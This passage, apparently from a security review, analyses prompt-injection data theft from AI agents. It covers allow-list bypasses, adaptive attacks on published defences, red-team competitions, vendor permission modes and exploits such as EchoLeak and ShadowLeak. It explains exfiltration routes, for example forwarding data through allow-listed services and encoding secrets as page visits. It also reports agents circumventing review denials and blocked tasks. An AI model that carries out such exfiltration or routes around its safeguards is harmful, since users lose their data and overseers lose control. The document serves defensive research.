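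Singh and Srinivasa count any disclosure to the approved service as harmful, whether or not the attacker could read it there. The attacker benefits only if they can get the data from the service, which can happen if the agent uploads it to the attacker's own account. *Claude Pirate*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrated this in a real product whose default list of permitted sites included the developer's own file service. A permitted site may also display the data publicly, as a code-hosting platform does when the agent comments on a public project.

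Developers therefore need to check who can receive data at each listed service, and preferably restrict the agent to the user's own account there. A test should include attacks that try to send data to the listed services as well as to an address that obviously belongs to an attacker.

### Tasks that need open destinations

Some tasks need only a few destinations. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, a sales database. The agent needs to reach only Salesforce and the system holding the records, so a short list of allowed destinations barely limits its usefulness. An agent that researches a topic on the open web can't have such a list, because the useful sites aren't known beforehand.

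Web search makes the problem harder because the same tool can bring in the attack and send out the data. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), an agent finds a malicious page during an ordinary search, and the page makes the agent send a company's internal data out through its next web request. Blocking unfamiliar sites would stop the theft, but also much of the research the user asked for.

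*aiAuthZ* (2026) tested restricting payments to a list of known payees on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using two models from 2026. The list reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 100% to 80% for both models, because it blocked a first payment to a new payee. Neither model had followed the attack without a defence, so the list had no measurable benefit in this test. Restricting email to known recipients would cause a similar problem, because people often need to write to someone for the first time.

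OpenAI's agents automatically fetch only addresses that its crawler has already seen, a rule that keeps more of the web available than a list of allowed sites. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the rule a significant improvement but points out a remaining leak. An attacker with 36 pages that the crawler has seen can assign one to each letter and digit, then have the agent spell out a secret by visiting them in order. An eight-digit account number would take eight visits. With 1,000 such pages, each visit could convey three digits, so the same number would take three visits. The post suggests that preventing repeat visits to the same address within a session would make this harder.

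Another option is to choose the destination from trusted records while the agent works. For example, a rule in *Environment Steering* can require that the product an agent buys comes from the user's order history, not from an advertisement it read. If the agent breaks a rule, the software blocks the call and shows the agent which sources to use instead. On AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes online shopping, this reduced attack success to 0%, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without a defence. Across four benchmarks, attack success fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

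These figures cover several kinds of harmful action, not only data theft. The researchers also had a language model draft rules for each benchmark task from the user's request, then checked them by hand. In a real mailbox, somebody would have to write and check a rule for each new kind of request, including requests where the right recipient's address appears only in a message from a stranger.

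## Tests in which the attacker adapts or tries repeatedly

Most of the experiments described so far used attack texts that researchers wrote in advance and did not change when the agent resisted them. A real attacker can pick the best of those texts or write a better one, so the success rate of a fixed set is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve against the same agent. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, shows how far the true success rate is above that bound.

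*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on AgentDojo of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model's October 2024 version resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, where the best one succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, travel and banking accounts, which they were not designed for.

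To measure the effect of repetition separately, CAISI tried each attack 25 times across five attack goals, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the tries had been independent and every case equally vulnerable, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded at least once, so the agent must have consistently resisted the attack in some cases.

Two of the five goals involve stealing data. One is to send the user's two-factor authentication code to a stranger. The other is to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and demand a ransom. CAISI calls the success rate for the file theft low but warns against dismissing it, because a successful theft would do much more harm than sending a benign email. As with AgentDojo's other goals that take several steps, the rate may also exclude attempts that leaked data without completing every step.

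### Twelve defences that rely on a model's judgement

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. In each round of the automated attacks, a program proposes attack texts, scores the defended system's responses and uses the most promising texts to produce the next batch. Against agents, a language model wrote the new texts after seeing how the agent had responded to earlier ones, with up to 800 tries per case.

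| Type of defence | How it works | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks outside text, repeats the user's request or adds a protective instruction | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
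| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against users who try to extract harmful content from a model, not against planted instructions. The researchers tested eight of the other ten defences on AgentDojo agents, using 80 cases. All twelve defences depend on a model ignoring the attack or on a check recognising it, and none removes a tool or a destination.

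The table compares AgentDojo's standard attack text with the adaptive search for two of the models tested.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
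| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

MetaSecAlign is itself a model, so it has no row. Its rate rose from 5% to 96%.

The adaptive attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases, although the model looks perfectly safe under the fixed attack even without a defence. This difference is another reason for caution about Shavit's pilot with GPT-5.2.

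The adaptive columns reflect more tries as well as better wording, because a case counts as broken if any of the 800 tries succeeds. Among cases where the search succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across the combinations in the table.

The main finding, that attacks succeed more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, does not hold for GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting appears to have helped this model, although the researchers report that results vary considerably between searches. They expect a larger budget to produce high success rates against GPT-5 Mini too, but did not test this.

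They also held a competition with more than 500 participants. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. A defence that someone eventually breaks can still make successful attacks much rarer. With MELON, the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. Such shares also depend on the attackers' skill and effort. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was on. A filter that only blocks text should not make a model more vulnerable, so the rise probably reflects differences between participants.

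Nasr and colleagues do not report data theft separately. In their tests, the Protect AI filter sometimes misclassified the secret itself as an attack and removed it. This accidentally restricted the agent's data and made the theft impossible, because no rewording of the attack could extract a secret that the agent never received. The researchers excluded those goals from the filter's results.

They also left out AgentDojo's tool filter, CaMeL and a similar system called IPIGuard. Planted text cannot change the plans these systems make in advance, so the attack was "guaranteed to fail" in most of the chosen scenarios. The researchers ran no attacks against limits enforced in code, so the twelve broken defences are no evidence of whether such limits hold.

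### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI, ran a much larger competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios. Participants could see the agents' responses and revise their attacks. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, and every model failed at least once on every type of behaviour tested.

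The results separate leaks of private information from other attack goals. They also separate direct attacks, which the participant typed into the chat, from indirect attacks planted in content the agent read.

| Goal | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leak private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
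| Adopt a conflicting objective | 7.0% | Not reported |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The 29.8% figure is the closest to a leak rate for prompt injection, but it is a share of sessions, and a session may contain several attempts. Across all goals, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%.

Some of these agents' rules existed only in the prompt. In one scenario, a medical assistant could look up the records of 100 patients. Its prompt told it to look up only the current user's records, but the lookup tool accepted any patient's number, so participants only had to persuade the model to break the rule. If the records server had checked the number against the user's login, persuading the model would not have exposed other patients' records.

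Zou and colleagues then built a benchmark from 4,700 successful attacks. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios when each scenario was attacked once. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate approached 100% for most models. An attacker who has a collection of attacks that have already worked therefore needs far fewer tries than one starting from scratch.

Gray Swan's next large competition tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

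For each model, successes grew roughly in line with attempts. Dziemian (2026) concludes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, a post on Gray Swan's website, that more effort always produced more successes. This is true of the totals, but it does not show that attacks would eventually succeed in every scenario. Opus 4.5 resisted all attempts in the other 24 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues give separate rates for agents that use tools (4.8%), operate a computer (3.1%) or write code (2.5%), but not for data theft. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it also remained hidden from the user. The rates therefore understate harm, because the data has still been leaked even if the agent mentions the theft. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, roughly twice its official success rate.

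CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* mentions a separate evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were easier than leading US models to trick into sending out users' login credentials. It gives no rates for this result.

### What effort achieves against a removed tool

A planted instruction causes a leak only if the model obeys it and the software leaves a way to send the data out:

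Leak rate = share of cases with a usable route × share of those cases in which the model obeys

Better wording and repeated tries raise the second factor. They leave the first unchanged if code enforces the restriction.

AgentDojo's tool filter leaves the agent with the tools an attack needs in an estimated 17% of cases, so a better attack could raise the success rate from 7.5% to 17% at most. This limit assumes that the attack goals stay the same and that the filter picks the right tools. The filter's relative protection would hardly change. It reduced the fixed attack's success rate by 84%, from 47.7% to 7.5%, and would reduce the rate by 83%, from 100% to 17%, if the model always obeyed the attacker. By contrast, MELON reduced the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro by 100% with the fixed attack but by only 11% with the adaptive one.

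Once developers remove a tool, the attacker's best option is to look for a permitted one that can do the same job. Adaptive tests are therefore still useful against limits enforced in code, because they can reveal routes that the designers missed. Developers can also look for these routes themselves, because they can list and check an agent's tools and permitted destinations, which they can't do for every possible wording of an attack.

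Dongol's fence theorem covers every wording of an attack, but it assumes that the attacker can't see refused requests. Adaptive attackers learn from refusals, and Dongol notes that an error message or a log could reveal the refused requests. The agent's choice of which tool to request could then leak a secret even if the software refuses every call.

### Which permission systems have faced adaptive attacks

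The competitions mainly tested whether participants could persuade a model to misuse tools it still had. The main results for tool restrictions come from fixed attacks. AgentDojo tested its filter with the benchmark's own attack texts, and Shavit replayed recorded attacks against his rules. The AgentDojo results for CaMeL and FIDES also provide little evidence about attackers who revise their methods, because the benchmark comes only with fixed attacks.

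Some tests of destination limits come closer to simulating an attacker who adapts and tries repeatedly. *The Framing Gap* used reworded and encoded attacks against an allow-list, and Singh and Srinivasa aimed theirs at an approved service. But the researchers adapted these attacks by hand, and neither experiment gave an attacker hundreds of tries to find a permitted route.

Nasr and colleagues suggest testing plan-first systems on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads, as with the landlord's notices in AgentDojo. In a demanding test of a permission mode, testers would also tell attackers which tools and destinations remain available, let them choose what to steal, and measure how much data reaches them.

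Attacks that build up over several sessions, for example through the agent's memory, need separate tests. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that evaluates attacks of this kind.

### Whether unlimited tries are realistic

Defenders can reply that no real attacker gets 800 tries with full feedback. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually cannot see its tool calls, and repeated suspicious messages may alert the user or the provider. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. The 2026 competition also favoured attackers. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to cause, and the organisers asked for the providers' additional filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues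 therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

The reply is right about how to read the percentages. The 0.5% is the share of deliberate attacks that succeeded. Dziemian argues that even this rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside messages a day, but most of those messages contain no attack. The number of leaks depends on how many messages contain attacks, which a competition cannot measure.

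The reply is weaker as a reason to trust a model's resistance, because an attacker who can open an account with the same product can test attacks on their own data, see every response, and send the victim only the text that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally broken, at least half succeeded again. The 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Practising on a weak model helps much less against a strong one. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5.

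These reruns kept the original scenarios, but a real victim's mailbox and request would differ from those in the attacker's practice account. This difference may not protect the victim much, since CAISI's attacks succeeded on tasks and accounts that their writers had not used to develop them. An attacker can also send one tested message to thousands of people, which gives thousands of tries while contacting each person only once. Limiting how often each sender can reach an agent would not stop an attack that succeeds on the first message.

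## What developers report about their own restrictive modes

The competitions tested whether people could get a model to misuse tools it already had. Companies that sell agents can also measure the effect of a restriction by running the same attack on a real product with the restriction on and then off. OpenAI and Anthropic describe their restrictive modes in detail, but they have published few such comparisons, and most of those are for coding agents.

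### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's optional limit on outbound connections, in February 2026 for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans and extended it to personal accounts in June. The company aims it at people such as executives and security staff and considers it unnecessary for most users. OpenAI's help page lists these effects:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
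|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only |
| Deep research (long reports from many web sources) | Off |
| Agent mode (ChatGPT operates a browser for the user) | Off |
| Images | May not appear in ordinary replies, and none come from the web |
| Code written in Canvas, an editing window | No network access |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Memory, file uploads, sharing a conversation | Unchanged |
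| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

In the conference invitation example, ChatGPT couldn't fetch the attacker's address, because browsing in this mode sends no live requests outside OpenAI's own network. The limit on images blocks a second way to leak data. The list doesn't cover links that the user clicks, so for those ChatGPT presumably relies on the protections for web addresses that it also has when the mode is off.

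Memory and uploads can still bring private data and planted text into the same chat. A user can also turn the mode off for one chat, for instance to run deep research. That chat regains its outward connections and may load an instruction that an attacker planted in ChatGPT's memory while the mode was on. The help page doesn't address this case.

### Which apps still work

ChatGPT's apps link it to outside accounts such as mail and file storage. On a personal account, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and write actions, such as sending a message, "when those actions conflict with its security protections". Personal finance and shopping features also become unavailable. In a workspace that an organisation manages, apps can stay on in this mode, and administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, each member may use.

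OpenAI gives administrators this grading of the risk that an action will leak data:

| Risk | Action |
|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through an untrusted app |
| High | Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result |
| Medium | Reading through a trusted app |
| Medium | Searching an index of the organisation's data instead of the live service |

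Much of the grading depends on who can see what an action leaves behind. The same question arose in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment about uploads to an approved service. Even reading from an untrusted app is risky, because a search request can send private data to whoever runs the app.

The description of personal accounts has changed since June, when Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the mode allowed connectors that use synced data, a copy OpenAI already held, and blocked live access and write actions. Searching that copy sends nothing to the outside service, but the copy can still contain private mail and any planted email that arrived before the last sync.

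The current help page no longer states that synced connectors work on personal accounts, and its phrase about conflicts doesn't make clear which write actions are still possible. OpenAI doesn't explain whether it changed the product or only the description. Anyone testing the mode would therefore need to record the date and check which app actions work.

### A reduction without a number

OpenAI describes the mode as a way to "substantially reduce" data theft through prompt injection, but doesn't guarantee that it will prevent all theft. Leaks remain possible through apps that stay enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques. Neither the help page nor the announcement gives a leak rate with the mode on or off, or says how many ordinary tasks ChatGPT can still complete.

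OpenAI's description is useful evidence that the routes it lists are closed, because the company knows which requests its software can make. Outsiders can check part of this claim by planting instructions and watching whether data reaches a server they control. However, the description can't establish that the list is complete.

Willison (2026) welcomed the mode but inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. This inference is reasonable but doesn't supply the missing rate. The ChatGPT trials in *The Framing Gap* don't supply it either; they found no leaks and didn't compare the two settings.

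A direct test would put a canary in a connected mailbox, send the same planted emails with the mode on and off, and count the canaries that reach the attacker's server. In a managed workspace, the result would apply only to the apps and actions the administrators had enabled.

### How coding agents decide what may run

Coding agents read a user's files and run commands on the user's computer. Codex has its own network setting that lets users turn on internet access, list permitted domains and choose which types of web request to allow. OpenAI labels internet access "Elevated Risk". Allowing only requests that fetch pages wouldn't stop the theft in the invitation example, because it used such a request.

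Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code also offer several permission modes:

| Agent | Mode | What decides whether an action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual approval | The user |
| Claude Code | Plan | An instruction telling the model only to read |
| Claude Code | Auto | Fixed rules, then a separate model |
| Claude Code | Bypass permissions | No permission check |
| Codex | Auto-review | A sandbox, plus a second model that reviews certain commands outside it |
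| Codex | Full Access | No review |

Claude Code also has a sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, because users must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

The entry for plan mode comes from *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, Fu and colleagues tested a malicious router, a service that sits between a coding agent and the company running its model. The router added harmful tool calls to the model's responses, and Claude Code carried them out even in plan mode. Fu and colleagues explain that only the prompt enforces the mode's read-only rule.

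The router attack succeeded every time in all ten configurations of the four agents tested, but this doesn't measure how often prompt injection would succeed, because the attacker wrote the tool calls directly and didn't have to persuade a model. Requests to the reviewing models also passed through the malicious router. The finding about plan mode still matters for prompt injection, because the mode is read-only only as long as the model follows its instructions.

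### How often automatic approval fails

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscription plans. Reads and edits inside the user's project go ahead without review. A classifier model checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web fetches, and decides whether to allow or block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but none of the content the agent has read, so text planted in that content can't reach it directly. Shavit's reviewer has the same protection. A separate detector scans incoming content and warns the agent about suspected injections.

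The classifier has a quick first stage that blocks when in doubt and a slower second stage that reconsiders those blocks. Anthropic published error rates for both:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

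The second stage cuts false alarms to about a twentieth but roughly triples the number of missed thefts. The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases (95% Wilson interval about 9% to 30%). In those cases, the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted without any attacker being involved. The classifier usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

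The 5.7% is the share of Anthropic's synthetic theft attempts that the classifier missed. The leak rate also depends on how often agents attempt theft. If planted text made an agent attempt a theft in 10% of attacked runs, and the classifier missed real attempts as often as synthetic ones, the leak rate would be 0.57%.

An agent may also try more than once. After a block, Claude receives the reason and can look for another approach. The mode stops it after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Over three independent tries, a 5.7% miss rate would give a 16% chance of at least one miss. The chance would be lower if similar tries tend to succeed or fail together.

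Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests. In the study of permission prompts described earlier, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, compared with 13.6% for people. People refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. But the people tested weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose.

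Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked auto mode. After Anthropic used some of Apollo's successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% was measured partly on attacks Anthropic had seen. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks covered several kinds of harm, so the 7% doesn't describe data theft alone.

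### The same attacks under different modes

Anthropic also paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code and Codex under different permission modes. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic hadn't seen the scenarios, and the attacks had been tuned on an older Claude model that wasn't among those tested.

| Agent and model | Mode | Successful attacks |
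|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | Bypass permissions | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Code, recent Claude models | Auto | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |

The Codex results compare two modes using the same model and attacks, a type of comparison that is missing for Lockdown Mode. Auto-review reduced successful attacks by 69%. The sandbox and the reviewing model may each account for some of that reduction, but the figures don't separate their effects.

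The Claude results provide little evidence about auto mode, because the attacks almost never worked without it. Shavit's live pilot had the same problem. The zero successes in 720 runs per model also come from only 72 scenarios. With 72 as the sample size, the Wilson formula gives an upper limit of about 5% on the attack success rate for each model.

Successful attacks included fraud and phishing as well as data theft, so none of these figures is a leak rate. Nobody revised the attacks in response to auto mode's classifier. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests left out safeguards in its own and OpenAI's browser extensions, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review. Keeping the scenarios from Anthropic reduces the risk that it tuned its product to them, but the company still chose which comparison to pay for and chose to publish this one, in which its competitor did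 worse.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode may not have caused the difference, because users chose their modes and may have used them for different work. A session can also have less protection than its nominal mode implies. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

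### When the agent meets a refusal

Replayed logs and Dongol's fence theorem don't cover an agent that reacts to a refusal by trying something else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives some evidence of how often this happens. In one test, each run began just after Auto-review had denied a request. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs. Most of these attempts repeated a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs the model exploited a gap in a badly configured review system. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts.

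The results were worse when the working environment blocked the task, for example with an access-denied error. Sol looked for another way to do the forbidden task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes, and OpenAI switched off the surrounding safeguards, many of which would plausibly have stopped the workaround. The tests involved no attacker, and an agent acting on a planted instruction might persist more or less often. Still, these rates are high enough that it is unsafe to assume an agent will stop trying to steal data after it is blocked.

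### Prompt-injection results in system cards

Developers also publish prompt-injection results in their system cards. OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 0.21% of the time against Astra. OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 and then Astra. The test therefore shows resistance to a type of attacker the models had trained against, and is weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar types.

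Gray Swan, the company behind the two public competitions, ran an outside test with 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for Sol. The attackers' goals included data theft, data destruction and unauthorised payments, and the card gives no separate leak rate.

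Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 also includes a Gray Swan test. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes a passage that gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for Sol. OpenAI's card reports 27.0% for Sol on a different set of attacks. Comparing Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% would therefore confuse differences between the tests with differences between the models.

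Some of Anthropic's results show the effect of adding safeguards around a model:

| Model and setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Chrome extension | 1 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 1 | 31.5% | 0.5% |

The first row comes from Anthropic, and the last comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. VentureBeat also reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. The same model can therefore look safe or highly vulnerable, depending on where it works and how often an attacker tries.

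The tests for Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5 differed, so the higher unprotected rate for Opus 4.8 doesn't mean that the newer model is easier to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 3%, by the Wilson formula.

These comparisons show whether a model and its safeguards resist planted text, but they don't show what happens when a developer removes a tool or limits where data may go. Developers also choose which tests to keep reporting. OpenAI has retired its tests of attacks through connectors because recent models score so well on them, although those tests came closer than most to the situation of a user with a connected mailbox. According to VentureBeat, the earlier GPT-5.5 card covered only connector attacks that OpenAI already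 knew about. High scores on those tests therefore don't rule out new attacks through connected accounts.

### Data leaks without an attacker

The Astra card gives separate rates for data exfiltration in another test, which had no planted instructions. The agents worked in simulated mail, messaging and sales applications, where ambiguous requests and complicated permissions could lead them to disclose data by mistake. OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user.

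| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

With Sol, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions by 81% but data exfiltration by only 38%. With Astra, it made no meaningful difference to exfiltration. An agent can easily recognise that it should ask the user before making a purchase, but it can disclose private data in an ordinary message without noticing that it needs approval. The policy is also set in the prompt rather than enforced in code.

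OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary use leaks data. But even the strongest model in the test disclosed data in more than 4% of runs where nobody was trying to steal it, so a count of successful injections can miss a large source of leaks.

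## Leaks demonstrated in products with connected accounts

Independent security researchers also look for leaks in finished products. They connect a test account, plant instructions where an attacker could put them, and try to get private data to a place they control. If they succeed, they usually report the flaw to the product's maker and publish the details once the maker has fixed it. These demonstrations cover the whole theft, including parts of the product that a simulated agent lacks, such as the browser that displays answers. Five demonstrations from 2025 and 2026 involved mail or files connected to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT.

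### Trusted addresses that passed data on

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material from their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs reported a flaw in it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack that began with an email from any outside address. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material. It then followed instructions planted in the email and put private data into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser requested the image automatically. "Zero-click" means the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link, although they had to use Copilot.

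Copilot already had several defences. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injections, but it failed to catch an email worded as if for a human reader. A filter removed outside links from answers, but it missed some ways of writing them. An allow-list limited the sites from which the browser could load images, and it blocked the researchers' first attempt to load one from their own server.

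The researchers then searched the list, which had about 30 distinct entries, for a service that would contact another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They also found one in Teams that required no action from the employee. The browser contacted Teams, as the list allowed, and Teams then requested an address on the attacker's server that contained the private data.

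The allow-list restricted only the first destination. Here an approved service forwarded the data to someone else, whereas in Singh and Srinivasa's experiment an approved service accepted data it shouldn't have received. Microsoft's ownership of the address did not prevent the leak. A developer who relies on an allow-list has to know what each listed service does with a request, and one domain can offer hundreds of functions.

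Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory in June, according to the case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). The study's subtitle calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it targeted a real product. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, as SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. The basic method wasn't new, since Willison (2025) had already seen similar thefts in a dozen products, in which the data left when the user clicked a link.

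A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), from the security company Varonis, described an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that sent data out through Bing, another Microsoft service on the allow-list. Bing's image search fetches pictures from addresses that users supply, so it could forward private data just as Teams had. Bing was already in the copy of the allow-list that Ravia published in 2025. Copilot also had a safeguard that turned image code in its answers into plain text, but it ran only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image.

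The planted text in SearchLeak was part of a link to a genuine Microsoft site. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot treated the text as the victim's own request and searched their mailbox. The demonstration stole an email's subject line, which can contain a security code. Varonis reports that the attack could also reach calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. ThreatCluster, an automated news summary, dates Microsoft's fix to early June 2026 and mentions no known exploitation. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Atlassian has also fixed a flaw that let one crafted link make its Rovo assistant leak company data.

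Attacks through links are a problem for defences that base permissions on the user's request. AgentDojo's tool filter, for example, depends on the user having written the request. In SearchLeak, the attacker wrote it, so such a filter would have allowed the mailbox search.

### Requests from the provider's own servers

In both Copilot cases, the victim's browser made the first request. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a theft from ChatGPT that did not involve the browser. The researchers used ChatGPT's deep research mode with access to Gmail and the web. They sent the test account an email with planted instructions, which an attacker could hide from a human reader. The user then asked for research on that day's emails. The agent found an employee's name and address in another message and opened the attacker's URL with those details attached.

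This request came from OpenAI's servers, so the employer's network monitoring could not detect or block it. Radware notes that OpenAI restricted which sites ChatGPT's answers could load images from, but found no comparable limit on the pages that the agent opened itself.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware's account doesn't describe any thefts from real users or quote OpenAI on whether any occurred.

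The researchers report a 100% success rate in repeated tests but don't give the number of tests. If they ran ten, the 95% Wilson interval would extend down to about 72%. OpenAI later reproduced a restructuring email that had a 50% success rate and closely matches the one Radware published. The success rates may differ because Radware prepared several versions of the email, or because the model had changed between tests.

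The 100% also applies only to the final version of the attack. ChatGPT refused the researchers' first, direct requests for the data, and some later versions worked only part of the time. The researchers developed this adaptive attack on an account they controlled, improving the email based on the agent's responses and the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed.

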